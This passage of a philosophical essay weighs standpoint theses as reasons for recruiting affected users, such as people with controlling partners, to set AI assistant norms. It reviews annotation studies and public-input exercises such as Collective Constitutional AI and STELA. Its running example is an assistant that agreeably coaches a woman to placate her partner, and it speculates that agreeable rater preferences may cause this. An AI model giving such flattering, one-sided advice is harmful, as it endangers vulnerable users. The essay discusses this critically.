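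They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It fell from .111 to .066. The fall came from the religion and gender posts, which 12 people labelled in each condition. On immigration, where the sample was largest, alpha rose slightly, from .082 to .096.

On posts about gender alone, reflection left the average harm rating almost unchanged (2.94 without it and 2.88 with it) but increased the spread, because some people's ratings rose while others' fell. Some gave lower ratings, explaining that they had never come across the hostile meaning in their own lives. For religion, people's ratings rose together, and the average went from 2.53 to 3.33.

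Participants who had just talked about their identity may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues argue that this would have made the labels converge, whereas their spread increased. This doesn't quite follow, because people differ in how much they try to please a researcher. If some raise their ratings and others don't, the labels will spread out as well as go up.

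The scene participants read first may have caused part of the effect. The religion scene described a bakery that celebrated a minority holiday and then received hostile reviews and calls for a boycott. Someone who has just read this may well be quicker to see hostility in a post about religion, whether or not she has thought about her own life. The gender scene, in which students on both sides complained of unfair treatment, had no such obvious victim, and the average rating for gender didn't rise. The experiment can't separate the effect of the scene from that of the reflection, because no group read the scene and then labelled posts without reflecting.

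In the story stage, 5 of the 12 stories that the researchers checked against the conversations contained something the participant's answers didn't support. Two of the 12 participants ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, whatever the post said. Participants drew on their own position in their reasons much more often than the control group did, but only when they used a theme from the story. Some people may therefore have been reasoning from a language model's version of their lives.

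Munir and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. It was preliminary, the posts were synthetic and selected to divide people, and some cells had only six participants. They regard their effects as an upper bound on how much reflection would change judgments of ordinary posts.

### What a few minutes of reflection can test

The experiment is evidence against the automatic privilege thesis, as far as one study can be, because belonging to the relevant group didn't reliably change the labels. It doesn't test the inversion thesis, because nobody knows which labels were right. If a migrant and a non-migrant disagree about the post on hometowns, one may have noticed an insinuation that the other missed, or may have imagined it. Knowing who wrote the post and what they meant would help settle this, but the post is synthetic and has no such author.

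People judged differently after thinking about their position, but this is not good evidence for the achievement thesis, because the reflecting stage was very unlike consciousness-raising. It added about ten minutes to the session. Each participant spoke only to a language model that was instructed to ask about personal experience and not about causes, so nobody heard that a stranger had been through the same thing or asked who benefits from it. Sarachild's groups took months and examined the excuses that women made for their situation, whereas a model instructed to preserve a person's own words would preserve her excuses too.

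Participants came closest to comparing their judgments after the labelling, when they saw how up to three others had labelled the same post and why, and then wrote about why they had differed. In a sample of 24, 13 attributed the difference to their own position. One immigrant credited education rather than immigration, although their explanations during the labelling had relied on knowing how people talk about immigrants. Nobody labelled the posts again, so the study can't show whether seeing other people's reasons changed anyone's mind.

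### The emotional cost of reflection

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to reflect during labelling and looked more closely at how they experienced it. The 30 crowd workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how these had affected their lives. Each then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Afterwards they highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reading, and explained why. Five of them gave hour-long interviews. The study shows in detail how people reflected, but it had no control group, so it can't measure how reflection affects ratings.

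One Black woman thought the beauty advertisement treated darker skin as inferior, while another said its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Someone who accepts the achievement thesis would say that the second woman might come to see her unhappiness as something she had learned from advertisements like this one. But reflecting on her ethnicity didn't lead her to that view, and perhaps she would have needed other people to help her reach it.

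A few workers did notice something new. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on rereading it she saw that the demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Anyone can check this by rereading the advertisement, so it is better evidence of improved judgment than any change in a rating. Others became more cautious. One white man said he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a Black woman said she tended to overlook disabled people's needs because she did not understand them first-hand.

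The reflection upset some workers. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood efforts to fit in, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some workers wrote almost nothing, or something unrelated, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to hold back. The workers earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average, so they had little reason to relive anything painful to produce a better label. If the people with the worst experiences hold back most, the written reflections will understate those experiences.

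A woman with a controlling partner would face a more serious risk. In a reflection stage like the one Munir and colleagues built, she would answer questions about her marriage, and the system would turn her answers into a first-person story that stayed available on her screen while she worked.

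## Which thesis justifies recruiting affected users to set AI norms

Helping to set a norm takes time, and a woman with a controlling partner could be in danger if he found out that she was doing it. A developer who asks her, and not some safer volunteer, needs a good reason. That affected people see the harms is only part of one. She could see a harm clearly and have no idea what the norm should be, and the company's recruiters might never reach her. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

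1. Developers miss certain harms that their systems do.
2. Affected users have evidence of those harms.
3. That evidence bears on which norm is right.
4. The recruitment process finds people who have the evidence and lets them use it.
5. So developers should use that process to bring affected users into the setting of norms.

### Testing the premises

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give examples of harms that developers missed. Some content-moderation models wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic at a disproportionate rate, and some failed to classify homophobic posts as hate speech. Fazelpour and Fleisher think problems like these often come from "perspectival homogenization", in which a choice made in building a system, such as whom to hire as labellers or how to combine their labels, excludes or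 weakens relevant disagreement, even if nobody intends it to.

The situated knowledge thesis is enough to explain why developers miss harms, but the automatic privilege thesis fits badly with the premise that they do. If being a woman were enough to see the harm an assistant does to women, any company with women on its staff would already have employees who see it. A defender could say that colleagues ignore these women, which certainly happens, but then the company should start by listening to its own employees.

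The premise that affected users have evidence holds for some harms but not others. The Cardiff University bloggers, answering a reader, mention comparative wrongs, in which one group is treated worse than another and a single person's experience may not show it. Suppose an assistant gives fuller legal information to people who write in standard English than to those who write in a dialect. Each user sees only her own answer, which may look good. The developer could quickly find the difference by sending the same questions in both forms.

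The inversion thesis best explains why users have evidence when they do, and it doesn't require them to have interpreted that evidence correctly. A woman who asks how to be less "difficult" and receives a list of ways to placate her partner has a clear example of a bad reply on her phone, even if she found it helpful. The achievement thesis explains why she may not report it. An organiser may learn much more by asking her what the assistant told her and what happened that evening than by asking whether it has ever harmed her.

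*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the choice of a norm into three steps: identifying the reasons that are relevant in a situation, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict on what the AI system should do. Affected users' experience helps most with identifying reasons. For example, a partner may read the screen, which is a reason for caution that a developer may never have considered. Experience helps less with measuring how much this reason matters compared with other users' interest in a frank answer.

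An achieved standpoint can also help people judge how strong a reason is, because some reasons seem stronger than they are. For example, "it keeps the peace" sounds like a good reason to advise a woman to give way. A group that has asked who benefits from peace kept this way may give that reason less weight, and can explain why.

The premise about process is the easiest for developers to get wrong without realising it. Suppose nine people label a post, and only two recognise an insult in it. If the majority decides, the two lose unless three others agree with them. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that hiring more people from the same demographic group won't solve this if the new people haven't had the chance to learn to recognise the insult. Such hiring also leaves the company falsely confident that it has included the group.

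Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that developers build partnerships with community leaders, experts, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, because these are more likely to include people with a relevant standpoint. This advice follows from the achievement thesis, but they don't discuss Táíwò's worry about elite capture, which applies here because the people who lead such organisations are often among the more advantaged members of the group they speak for. An organiser could partly allow for this by asking an organisation to introduce her to members who hold no office.

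Recruiting the right people is of little use if the task doesn't let them share what they know. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows about other datasets that somebody could combine with it. She looks like an outlier if she can only tick a box, but if she can write down her reason, anyone can check it, and it no longer matters that only she thought of it.

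### Four jobs

How well the premises hold depends on what the developer wants people to do. The task might be reporting a harm, diagnosing its causes, drafting a norm or deciding whether to adopt it, and someone can be excellent at one of these tasks and no better than average at another.

The Cardiff bloggers make a similar division. They borrow an account in which inquirers choose questions, investigate them, and eventually close them. They think the advantage of oppressed people affects the different stages, but the advice they develop, to seek evidence from the oppressed, applies to investigation. Reporting and diagnosing belong to that stage, whereas deciding on a norm closes the question.

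| Job | Automatic privilege: recruit any member | Inversion: recruit people with the relevant experience | Achievement: recruit organised groups and trained outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting harms | Would support it, if the thesis were true | Strong support | Some support, for harms that people have learned to excuse |
| Diagnosing causes | Would support it, if the thesis were true | Weak support, since experience shows what happened better than why | Strong support for social causes, little for causes in the AI system |
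| Drafting norms | Little support even if true | Some support, since people can test a draft against their own case | Good support on what the norm is for and whom it should cover |
| Deciding on norms | No support even if true | No support | No support |

For reporting, a developer needs only a modest form of the inversion thesis. On what Jeong calls the strong version of epistemic advantage, if two people have the same money, training and contacts, the one from a marginalised background will be the better inquirer in the whole field, provided she has developed a critical awareness of her position. On the weak version, oppression improves only some useful abilities. Jeong's example is a researcher from a low caste in India who studies why women like her have trouble getting public relief after a disaster. She can talk to the women easily and knows their situation in detail, but this doesn't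 make her better at development studies as a whole, any more than a degree in statistics would.

Jeong considers the weak version trivial because it gives a university department no general reason to prefer her when it hires. But a developer writing a single norm wants people who know a great deal about one narrow thing, such as what a partner does when he finds a conversation on a phone, and the weak version is enough to justify looking for them.

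Diagnosing is harder to assign because a harmful reply usually has more than one cause. A survivors' group may be able to explain why a woman would describe herself as difficult and why a stranger would believe her, but that doesn't explain why the model accepted her description. Perhaps the people who rated its answers preferred agreeable ones, or its training data contained a lot of advice on being a more patient wife. The company's staff would have to investigate that. If they diagnose the problem alone, they may decide that the model is too agreeable and make it contradict everyone more often, which wouldn't train it to recognize that she was repeating her partner's description of her.

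Affected people and staff need to work on the same draft. People with the relevant experience can say what would have happened if they had received the reply a draft recommends. A group that has worked out why the harm happens can say who else it might happen to. Neither is likely to know how a particular sentence in the rules will affect a model's behavior, and staff can find out only by testing it.

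### Marginalised people and people whom AI has affected

The three theses are about marginalisation, not AI. A member of a marginalised group may never have been harmed by an AI system, and AI systems can harm people who aren't obviously marginalised. For example, a wealthy man whose wife reads his messages may have as much to fear from an AI system's blunt reply as a poor woman does, but an organiser who recruits only women won't hear from him.

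Some affected people have never used the system. A controlling husband might ask an assistant how to recover messages his wife has deleted, or how to persuade her to live on an allowance. If the assistant helps him, she suffers the consequences and has evidence of what he did, but doesn't know where his ideas came from. Only he and the company might know what the assistant said, so recruiting more women like her wouldn't reveal the assistant's part in the harm. Staff would have to test what it says to men like him.

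The experience a developer needs may also be spread across several people. A woman who left her partner in 2015 knows how he reacted to things he found on her phone, but he never found a conversation with an AI assistant. A woman who lives alone and uses an assistant every day knows how it tends to phrase its advice. Neither knows how he would have reacted to that phrasing, though together they could probably make a good guess.

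So when a developer wants reports of a harm, "people who have been through this" describes whom to recruit better than "members of this group" does. Marginalisation still matters because it affects who has been through the harm, whether anyone believed them, and whether they can afford to take part.

### Knowing a harm and knowing the best norm

Speakers of African American English can tell a developer which posts its filter has misclassified. Suppose they help sort 10,000 posts in the dialect and find 500 abusive and 9,500 harmless. The developer is choosing between a strict rule that removes 450 of the abusive posts and 950 of the harmless ones, and a lenient rule that removes 300 of the abusive posts and 190 of the harmless ones.

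The developer wouldn't have known any of these numbers without the speakers, but the speakers' knowledge doesn't show which rule is better. The strict rule catches 150 more abusive posts but also removes 760 more harmless ones, or about five for each. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad it is to lose a harmless post compared with reading an abusive one. The speakers may well disagree about this, since some wrote the harmless posts and others were the targets of the abusive ones.

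Keeling (2025), in *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, argues that people with a standpoint often know both what is wrong and what to do about it. Her example is the shortage of women in academic philosophy. Women know what makes the career unattractive, so they are well placed to suggest changes, such as more inclusive reading lists or a different format for talks.

This is a good argument for asking affected users to suggest remedies, but a weaker argument that their remedies will work. Someone may know exactly why she found a seminar unpleasant and still be wrong about whether a new format would have kept her in the profession, because other things might have driven her out anyway. With AI norms, a remedy for one group also changes the replies that everyone else gets, and the people harmed have no special evidence about those changes.

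### Knowing more and having authority to decide

Keeling's main proposal is about power. The political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which people's say in government depends on how competent they are. He argues that convicting someone on the verdict of an ignorant or irrational jury would be unjust, even if the verdict were correct. Voters also impose serious decisions on other people, so Brennan would give the vote only to those who pass a test of political and economic knowledge. He expects this group to be disproportionately white, male, well educated and well off.

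Keeling accepts much of Brennan's argument but replaces the test. In what she calls standpoint epistocracy, power would go to people who have achieved a marginalised group's standpoint. She considers an exam designed by community groups, a government made up entirely of such people, and a second chamber that works alongside elected politicians and can veto their decisions. She tentatively prefers the chamber as a starting point, and would reassess its members from time to time in case power had changed their outlook.

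An AI company could copy this by giving a survivors' group a veto over any norm on relationships. Keeling's argument for the veto would be that the company's staff lack a relevant kind of competence, and that mistakes do the most harm to people who are already badly off. A small loss of income, for example, hurts a poor person more than a rich one.

But the point about who suffers from mistakes doesn't favour people with a standpoint over other members of their group. If a woman should have a say because a bad norm could get her hurt, she should have one whether or not she has ever thought critically about her marriage. Keeling could reply that high stakes make it more important for decision-makers to be competent. That seems right, but decision-makers can often become competent enough by taking advice.

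The comparison with a jury also supports less than Keeling needs. A defendant's right to jurors who are awake, honest and able to follow the evidence doesn't imply that the cleverest juror should have a veto. If a case depends on fingerprints, an expert who may know far more about them than all twelve jurors put together gives evidence and answers the lawyers' questions, but the jury decides the verdict.

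Someone also has to decide who has a standpoint. Keeling suggests that an independent committee of community groups, which would themselves have the right competence, could choose the members of a ruling body. But someone would have to choose the committee. Brennan lets the general public decide what counts as competence in his system, but Keeling can't easily do that because she thinks much of the public lacks the relevant competence. An AI company would face the same problem on a smaller scale, and might be tempted to solve it by choosing a group that agreed with the company.

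Keeling responds to the worry that her rulers would know too little about everything else. She argues that marginalised people have to understand how the dominant group thinks to get by. She also expects them to be better than privileged people at recognising the limits of their own knowledge and listening to experts. Both may be true as tendencies, but these qualities would also make a survivors' group a good adviser, so they don't show that it should make the final decision.

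The Cardiff bloggers' advice, to seek evidence from oppressed people without deferring to them completely, resembles the court's treatment of an expert witness.

A developer who followed only this advice could interview affected users in January and publish the norm in June without speaking to them again. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* suggests a "necessary interlocutor" principle that would rule this out. It replaces the claim that everyone is the best judge of her own interests with a weaker one, that people should take part in deliberations about their interests even if other participants sometimes understand those interests better. The developer would then have to show affected users the draft and respond to their objections. A woman who is wrong about why her partner controls her money may still be right that a proposed reply would make him angry, and she might notice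 this only when she reads it.

### Diversity as a reason for recruiting

Some reasons for recruiting affected users don't require them to know more than anyone else. One is that groups often do better when their members differ. Jeong contrasts this with epistemic advantage, the view that oppression, together with critical reflection, makes individuals better inquirers, so a group improves by recruiting more of them. On the diversity view, a group improves because its members differ, and there is no need to rank them.

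Jeong describes two ways in which a mixture of backgrounds might help a group. Together, the members have more evidence and notice more assumptions. They also have different biases, so a mistaken belief that suits one member is less likely to suit all of them and go unchallenged.

One objection to recruiting women because they tend to know more about a question is that the organiser could instead test all the candidates and take those who know most. Jeong thinks this is awkward for the advantage view but harmless to the diversity view, which can recommend someone who isn't the most capable candidate. For a panel on AI norms, though, the objection is mostly good advice. If an organiser can find out who has lived with a controlling partner, she should, because being a woman is only a proxy for that experience.

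The diversity view also has a weakness, because it doesn't single out affected users. A retired magistrate, a priest, a call-centre manager, and a man who reads his wife's messages and sees nothing wrong with it would all bring evidence and assumptions that a company's engineers lack. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority opinion deserves a place, so the organiser needs some account of which differences are relevant. Jeong suggests that the weak version of epistemic advantage could help supply one by describing what marginalised people in particular are likely to add to a group. The diversity view therefore doesn't entirely replace the inversion thesis, because it depends on something like it to explain why these people should be included.

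It is also unclear how many affected users to recruit. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) describes three concepts of diversity that people tend to confuse. Suppose one adult in five has lived with a controlling partner, and an organiser has twenty seats to fill.

- On the egalitarian concept, a group is most diverse when each category has an equal share, so ten of the twenty should have had the experience.
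- On the representative concept, the group should match some wider population. If that is all adults, the number is four.
- On the normic concept, diversity is distance from whoever has usually held power. The organiser might then want fifteen, because people with this experience have rarely had any part in writing the rules.

The egalitarian concept of diversity rests on equal participation and the value of exploring many possibilities. The representative concept appeals to people who care about democracy. The normic concept draws on both social justice and standpoint theory. An organiser who wants help diagnosing causes would probably find the normic concept most useful, since four people may not have enough experience between them to find a pattern.

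Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that meta-analyses of ordinary teams find that diversity's effects on results range from positive to slightly negative. Diversity tends to help more with complex tasks than with routine ones, and more in groups that share power more equally. Drafting a norm is complex, but a panel that meets at the company's office under the company's lawyer doesn't share power equally.

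Diverse groups may also do better without their members noticing. In work by Katherine Phillips and colleagues, socially diverse groups were more likely to solve a problem correctly, but felt less comfortable and less certain. People in uniform groups often assume that others already know what they know, so they share less, and they hesitate to disagree with someone like themselves. If a developer asks participants how well a session went, uniform panels may get better ratings even when diverse panels do better work.

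Fazelpour and De-Arteaga conclude that diversity is more likely to bring these benefits in places that already value it for other reasons. A company that invites affected users only to get better norms may therefore be less likely to get better norms than one that also thinks those users ought to be included.

### Legitimacy as a reason for recruiting

The idea that affected people should have a say is usually a democratic one. Steingrüber and Baum compare democratic approaches, in which the people a norm affects determine its content, with epistocratic ones, in which experts or philosophical theories do. They point out that written constitutions and human ratings are methods for putting norms into a model, and that both are compatible with either approach. For example, a company could have a few philosophers provide all the ratings, or let the public vote on every line of the constitution.

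One democratic argument is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum think its defenders still have to show that people would end up better off. For example, the woman who wants to be less "difficult" knows better than anyone what she wants, but the advice she wants may still not be good for her.

The argument that interests them more has nothing to do with knowledge. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI system should do, and no one can show conclusively who is right. If a company builds its own answer into a system that other people have to use, it restricts what they can do without being able to justify this to them. Letting them take part might supply the missing justification. Steingrüber and Baum think that defenders of this argument have to establish four things:

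1. A company can coerce people through the norms it gives its AI system.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts couldn't avoid or justify the coercion in some other way.

They illustrate the claim about coercion with an assistant that refuses to buy meat. This might coerce someone who can't get groceries any other way, but not someone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. The same norm can therefore be coercive in one place and not in another. A woman who chats with an assistant on her phone can ignore its advice on her marriage or ask a different one. She would have a much stronger complaint if a benefits office accepted her application only through an assistant that insisted on copying her partner into every message.

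The claim that experts have no alternative is also questionable. They might admit their uncertainty and use a decision rule that accounts for it. One such rule, which Steingrüber and Baum take from William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Experts would score each option by how good it would be on each moral view, multiply each score by their confidence in that view, and add up the results.

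For instance, suppose a company is 60% confident that an assistant should stick to the question a user asked, and 40% confident that preventing harm matters most. On the first view, answering only her question scores 10, and also mentioning her partner's control scores 6. On the second, the scores are 0 and 10. The expected score for answering only the question is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and for also mentioning the control it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. The rule therefore favours mentioning the control, even though the company thinks the harm-prevention view is probably wrong. No users took part, and it is far from obvious that scores from two moral views belong on the same scale. But the company would have a reason for its choice that doesn't assume it knows the right answer.

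The rules of a democratic process already contain moral assumptions that somebody may reasonably reject, such as that every vote should count equally. If the process looks for norms that everyone can accept, it may also produce very little. Nearly everybody would agree that an assistant shouldn't put a user in danger, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention her partner's behaviour.

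Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mix of expert judgment and public participation may be best, along with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable. For example, a developer could ask the public which reasons matter and let experts add the ones the public missed.

If the democratic argument works, it justifies letting people decide the norm, the one role that no version of standpoint theory justifies giving them. But it justifies giving that role to everyone the norm affects, including women who have never examined their beliefs about their partners, users with kind partners who would find such a reply insulting, and arguably the partners themselves. A developer can't use standpoint theory to choose a small group for its insight and then present the group's decision as the will of affected people.

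### The controlling partner, job by job

The developer that has to choose a reply for the woman who wants to be less "difficult" can use this to decide whom to ask for what. The candidates are the woman herself, a second woman who left a similar man a year ago, a survivors' group, and a counsellor who has worked with the group.

If the developer wants reports of what happened, the best recruit is the second woman, along with as many others like her as it can find, including men. Her belief that she was just unlucky doesn't make her reports of what he did any worse. The woman who still lives with her partner has more recent evidence, but it would be irresponsible to contact her through a phone that he reads.

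The group and the counsellor are better at diagnosing. They would probably notice that "difficult" is her partner's word, and that the assistant accepted his side of the argument after hearing only one person's account. The staff should look for causes the group can't see, for instance by checking whether the raters who scored similar replies were asked to reward a supportive tone.

Suppose the group then drafts a norm that the assistant should gently raise the subject of control whenever a user mentions that her partner manages the money. The staff try it on 1,000 test conversations, of which 100 involve a controlling partner. The assistant raises the subject in 80 of those 100, but also in 180 of the other 900, where the couple has happily agreed that whoever is better with money should pay the bills, so only about three in ten of its warnings are correct.

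The group couldn't have known this, because people with happy marriages don't join survivors' groups. The staff suggest waiting until the user has mentioned both the money and the messages. With this version, the assistant raises the subject in 60 of the 100 conversations and only 9 of the other 900. The group might answer that some women don't mention the messages because they think it is normal for a husband to read them. The staff couldn't have learned that from the numbers. The group's answer suggests a third draft, in which the assistant first asks an ordinary question about how the couple make decisions.

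Somebody eventually has to choose between drafts that miss different people. The broader rule would reach 20 more women with controlling partners and bother 171 more people without one. Neither the group's understanding of control nor the staff's understanding of the model gives them a special right to make that choice. If the company decides, it should at least explain its reasons to the group and answer the objections.

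Under the democratic argument, the woman who asked the question has as good a claim as anyone to a say in the decision, even though she is the least reliable of the four on why her partner behaves as he does and the one the company can least safely ask.

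## Facilitating public input when insight has to be achieved

Suppose a developer is writing a norm for how an AI assistant should respond when a woman asks how to be less "difficult", and has found twenty-four people who once lived with a controlling partner and are willing to help. The developer still has to decide how to involve them, which depends on how it thinks people gain insight from such experience.

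If the automatic privilege thesis were true, they would only have to attend, and one of them would do as well as twenty-four.

If the inversion thesis is right, facilitators need to ask participants good questions about what they saw, not what caused it, and give them a safe way to answer. That might mean calling at an hour the participant chooses, from a number that doesn't identify the caller, and sending no reminder emails. Private interviews would work well for this, but groups might work less well because some people won't describe such an experience in front of strangers.

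If the achievement thesis is true, facilitators have to provide much more. People need time, because someone who has believed for ten years that she is difficult is unlikely to stop in ninety minutes. They also need to compare their experiences, and they need concepts, with a fair chance to discover that a concept doesn't fit their lives. However, the concepts will often come from the facilitator, who organises and guides the discussion.

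### Voting and ranking alone

The largest exercises so far have asked people for their judgments one at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes one that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco, ran in 2023. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

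Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. Huang and colleagues ranked each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement that 90% of one group and 50% of the other accept scores 0.45. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. They reworded the statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's constitution.

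*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives minorities some protection, because a statement that one opinion group mostly rejects will fail. But this protects only groups of people who vote alike across many subjects, and people with controlling partners are unlikely to form one. Suppose they make up 10% of both opinion groups, and someone proposes that the AI should answer only the question the user asked. All of them reject it, and 95% of everyone else accepts it. Agreement in each group is then 85.5%, the score is about 0.73, and the statement goes into the constitution. Suppose someone also proposes that the AI should bear in mind that another person may read the conversation. All of them accept this, as do 80% of everyone else. Agreement in each group is 82%, the score is about 0.67, and the statement fails.

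Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognise it. This is roughly the inversion thesis, but the researchers did not build it into their procedure. The survey company couldn't balance the sample by race, and the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that participants spoke for anyone else. These reasons are respectable, but as a result nobody can tell whether the people most at risk wanted something different. The researchers also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, though such people may have partners who use it.

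The general public wanted responses to be accessible to people with disabilities, which the constitution written by Anthropic's staff didn't specifically mention. On a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories than the model trained on Anthropic's, and the improvement on disability was comparatively large. A developer may not need anyone with an achieved standpoint to find gaps of this kind.

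Less encouragingly, Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic later adopted just one of the principles the public had voted for, even though the two constitutions shared only about half their ideas.

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general principles. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, fuller exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 invented requests to an assistant, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

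OpenAI had a model and a researcher separately read the rankings and explanations and draft changes to address the disagreements. For one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, which matters for the woman with the controlling partner because she also describes her problem indirectly. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI concedes that it didn't show participants the final proposals, and that more deliberation and expert advice should come before any bigger changes.

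The follow-up *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) used more of what the participants had written. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers, some written by participants. For each request, a participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could then add and rate her own. No other participant saw the criteria she added. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Someone who writes "assume that he may read this" and rates it 8 therefore adds 8 points to the score of an answer that satisfies it. If sixteen people had rated it 8 on average, it would have added 16.

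The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter one keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. They tested the scores on 982 people, who preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time.

Both companies assumed that people already have views and that the task is to collect and combine them accurately. This assumption is reasonable for many norms, and collecting existing views can reach far more people than discussion could. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. But if a participant thinks a partner's jealousy is a sign of love, a survey will record her view accurately without prompting her to reconsider it.

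### Groups that talk

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, used a method closer to the achievement thesis. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four American communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. To prepare, they asked four specialists per community, such as journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, for examples of hateful speech. They used these to generate conversations with a chatbot, and kept the ones that were neither obviously harmless nor obviously toxic. Each participant privately rated the conversations from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave reasons. Groups of four to six then discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules, which specialists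 on the communities reviewed.

Bergman and colleagues describe the discussions as eliciting "latent normative perspectives", which implies that participants already hold these views and the moderator only has to bring them out. On the achievement thesis, some of the most useful views don't exist until people have worked them out together, and one meeting gives them very little time to do that. The researchers also recruited by demographic group, which is probably a better proxy for experience of hate speech than for experience of a controlling partner.

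Peter and Devlin note that the STELA researchers merged the participants' contributions into a single set of general principles, as Huang and colleagues did. One of the resulting rules is that a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. That seems sensible in general, but it isn't enough to determine how an assistant should respond to a particular woman. Later researchers have applied community methods to particular uses. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), for example, describes a project that evaluates healthcare chatbots by combining data from community members with the judgment of specialists.

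The exercise that gave people the most time and control was about how newspapers report feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries, mostly activists, journalists and researchers. They wanted to produce a set of labelled articles that might help build or test an AI tool for better reporting. Between December 2024 and October 2025 they held one workshop in three languages, then one in Spanish and one in English. Afterwards 28 people kept labelling articles on their own, with a group chat and a weekly call.

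Like a developer, the researchers began with a draft list of good and bad practices, but they treated it as something for participants to correct, and participants did. When one facilitator showed a group an article the team had already labelled, participants found six more problems in it.

In one discussion, people from different parts of Latin America and the Caribbean read a Cuban article that said a man had inflicted "several machete blows" on a young woman. One participant had marked the phrase as sensational. Another pointed out that reports tend to name the weapon when people associate it with the poor, and that the stigma then attaches to the whole neighbourhood. She said in Puerto Rico, where almost all such killings involve guns, reporters often don't mention the weapon in the same way. The first participant said she now saw that the detail also marked the woman's community as violent,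 and she wanted to change the list's definition of "othering" to cover this.

This is a good example of what the achievement thesis predicts. She already had the article and the concept of othering, and she learned to apply the concept to a case she had labeled differently. Anyone can check her reasoning by comparing reports of rich and poor killers. But Gao and colleagues chose this conversation for their paper and had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how often discussion led people to an insight like hers, or to a worse label.

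They also found that discussion worked better when people had more in common. In the Spanish workshop, people from Mexico or from Central America could agree on changes to the list because they understood the same local circumstances. In the English workshop, participants came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and mostly learned how much their countries differed. Gao and colleagues wanted what they call a *tactical consensus*, an agreement that a particular group negotiates for a particular purpose without claiming that it holds everywhere.

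### Meeting apart from everyone else

Participants in both projects mostly talked with people who shared some part of their position. When members of a group discuss a public question among themselves before, or instead of, discussing it with others, political scientists call it *enclave deliberation*. The usual argument for it is that disadvantaged people in a mixed group spend much of their time explaining themselves, or say less because more confident people talk over them. For example, if a woman says that her partner checks her phone, the group may spend the rest of the meeting discussing whether she gave him a reason to.

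Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond defended the practice in 2009 with a case study of a public forum of disempowered people. The participants gained knowledge and confidence, considered a range of views, and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that such groups always shut out other views.

Other research is more worrying. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and put them in separate groups by city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and participants gave their opinions privately before and after. Discussion made the Boulder groups more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and it made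 views within each group more alike. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It can happen because most of the arguments people hear support the side they already favour, and because they like to agree with those around them.

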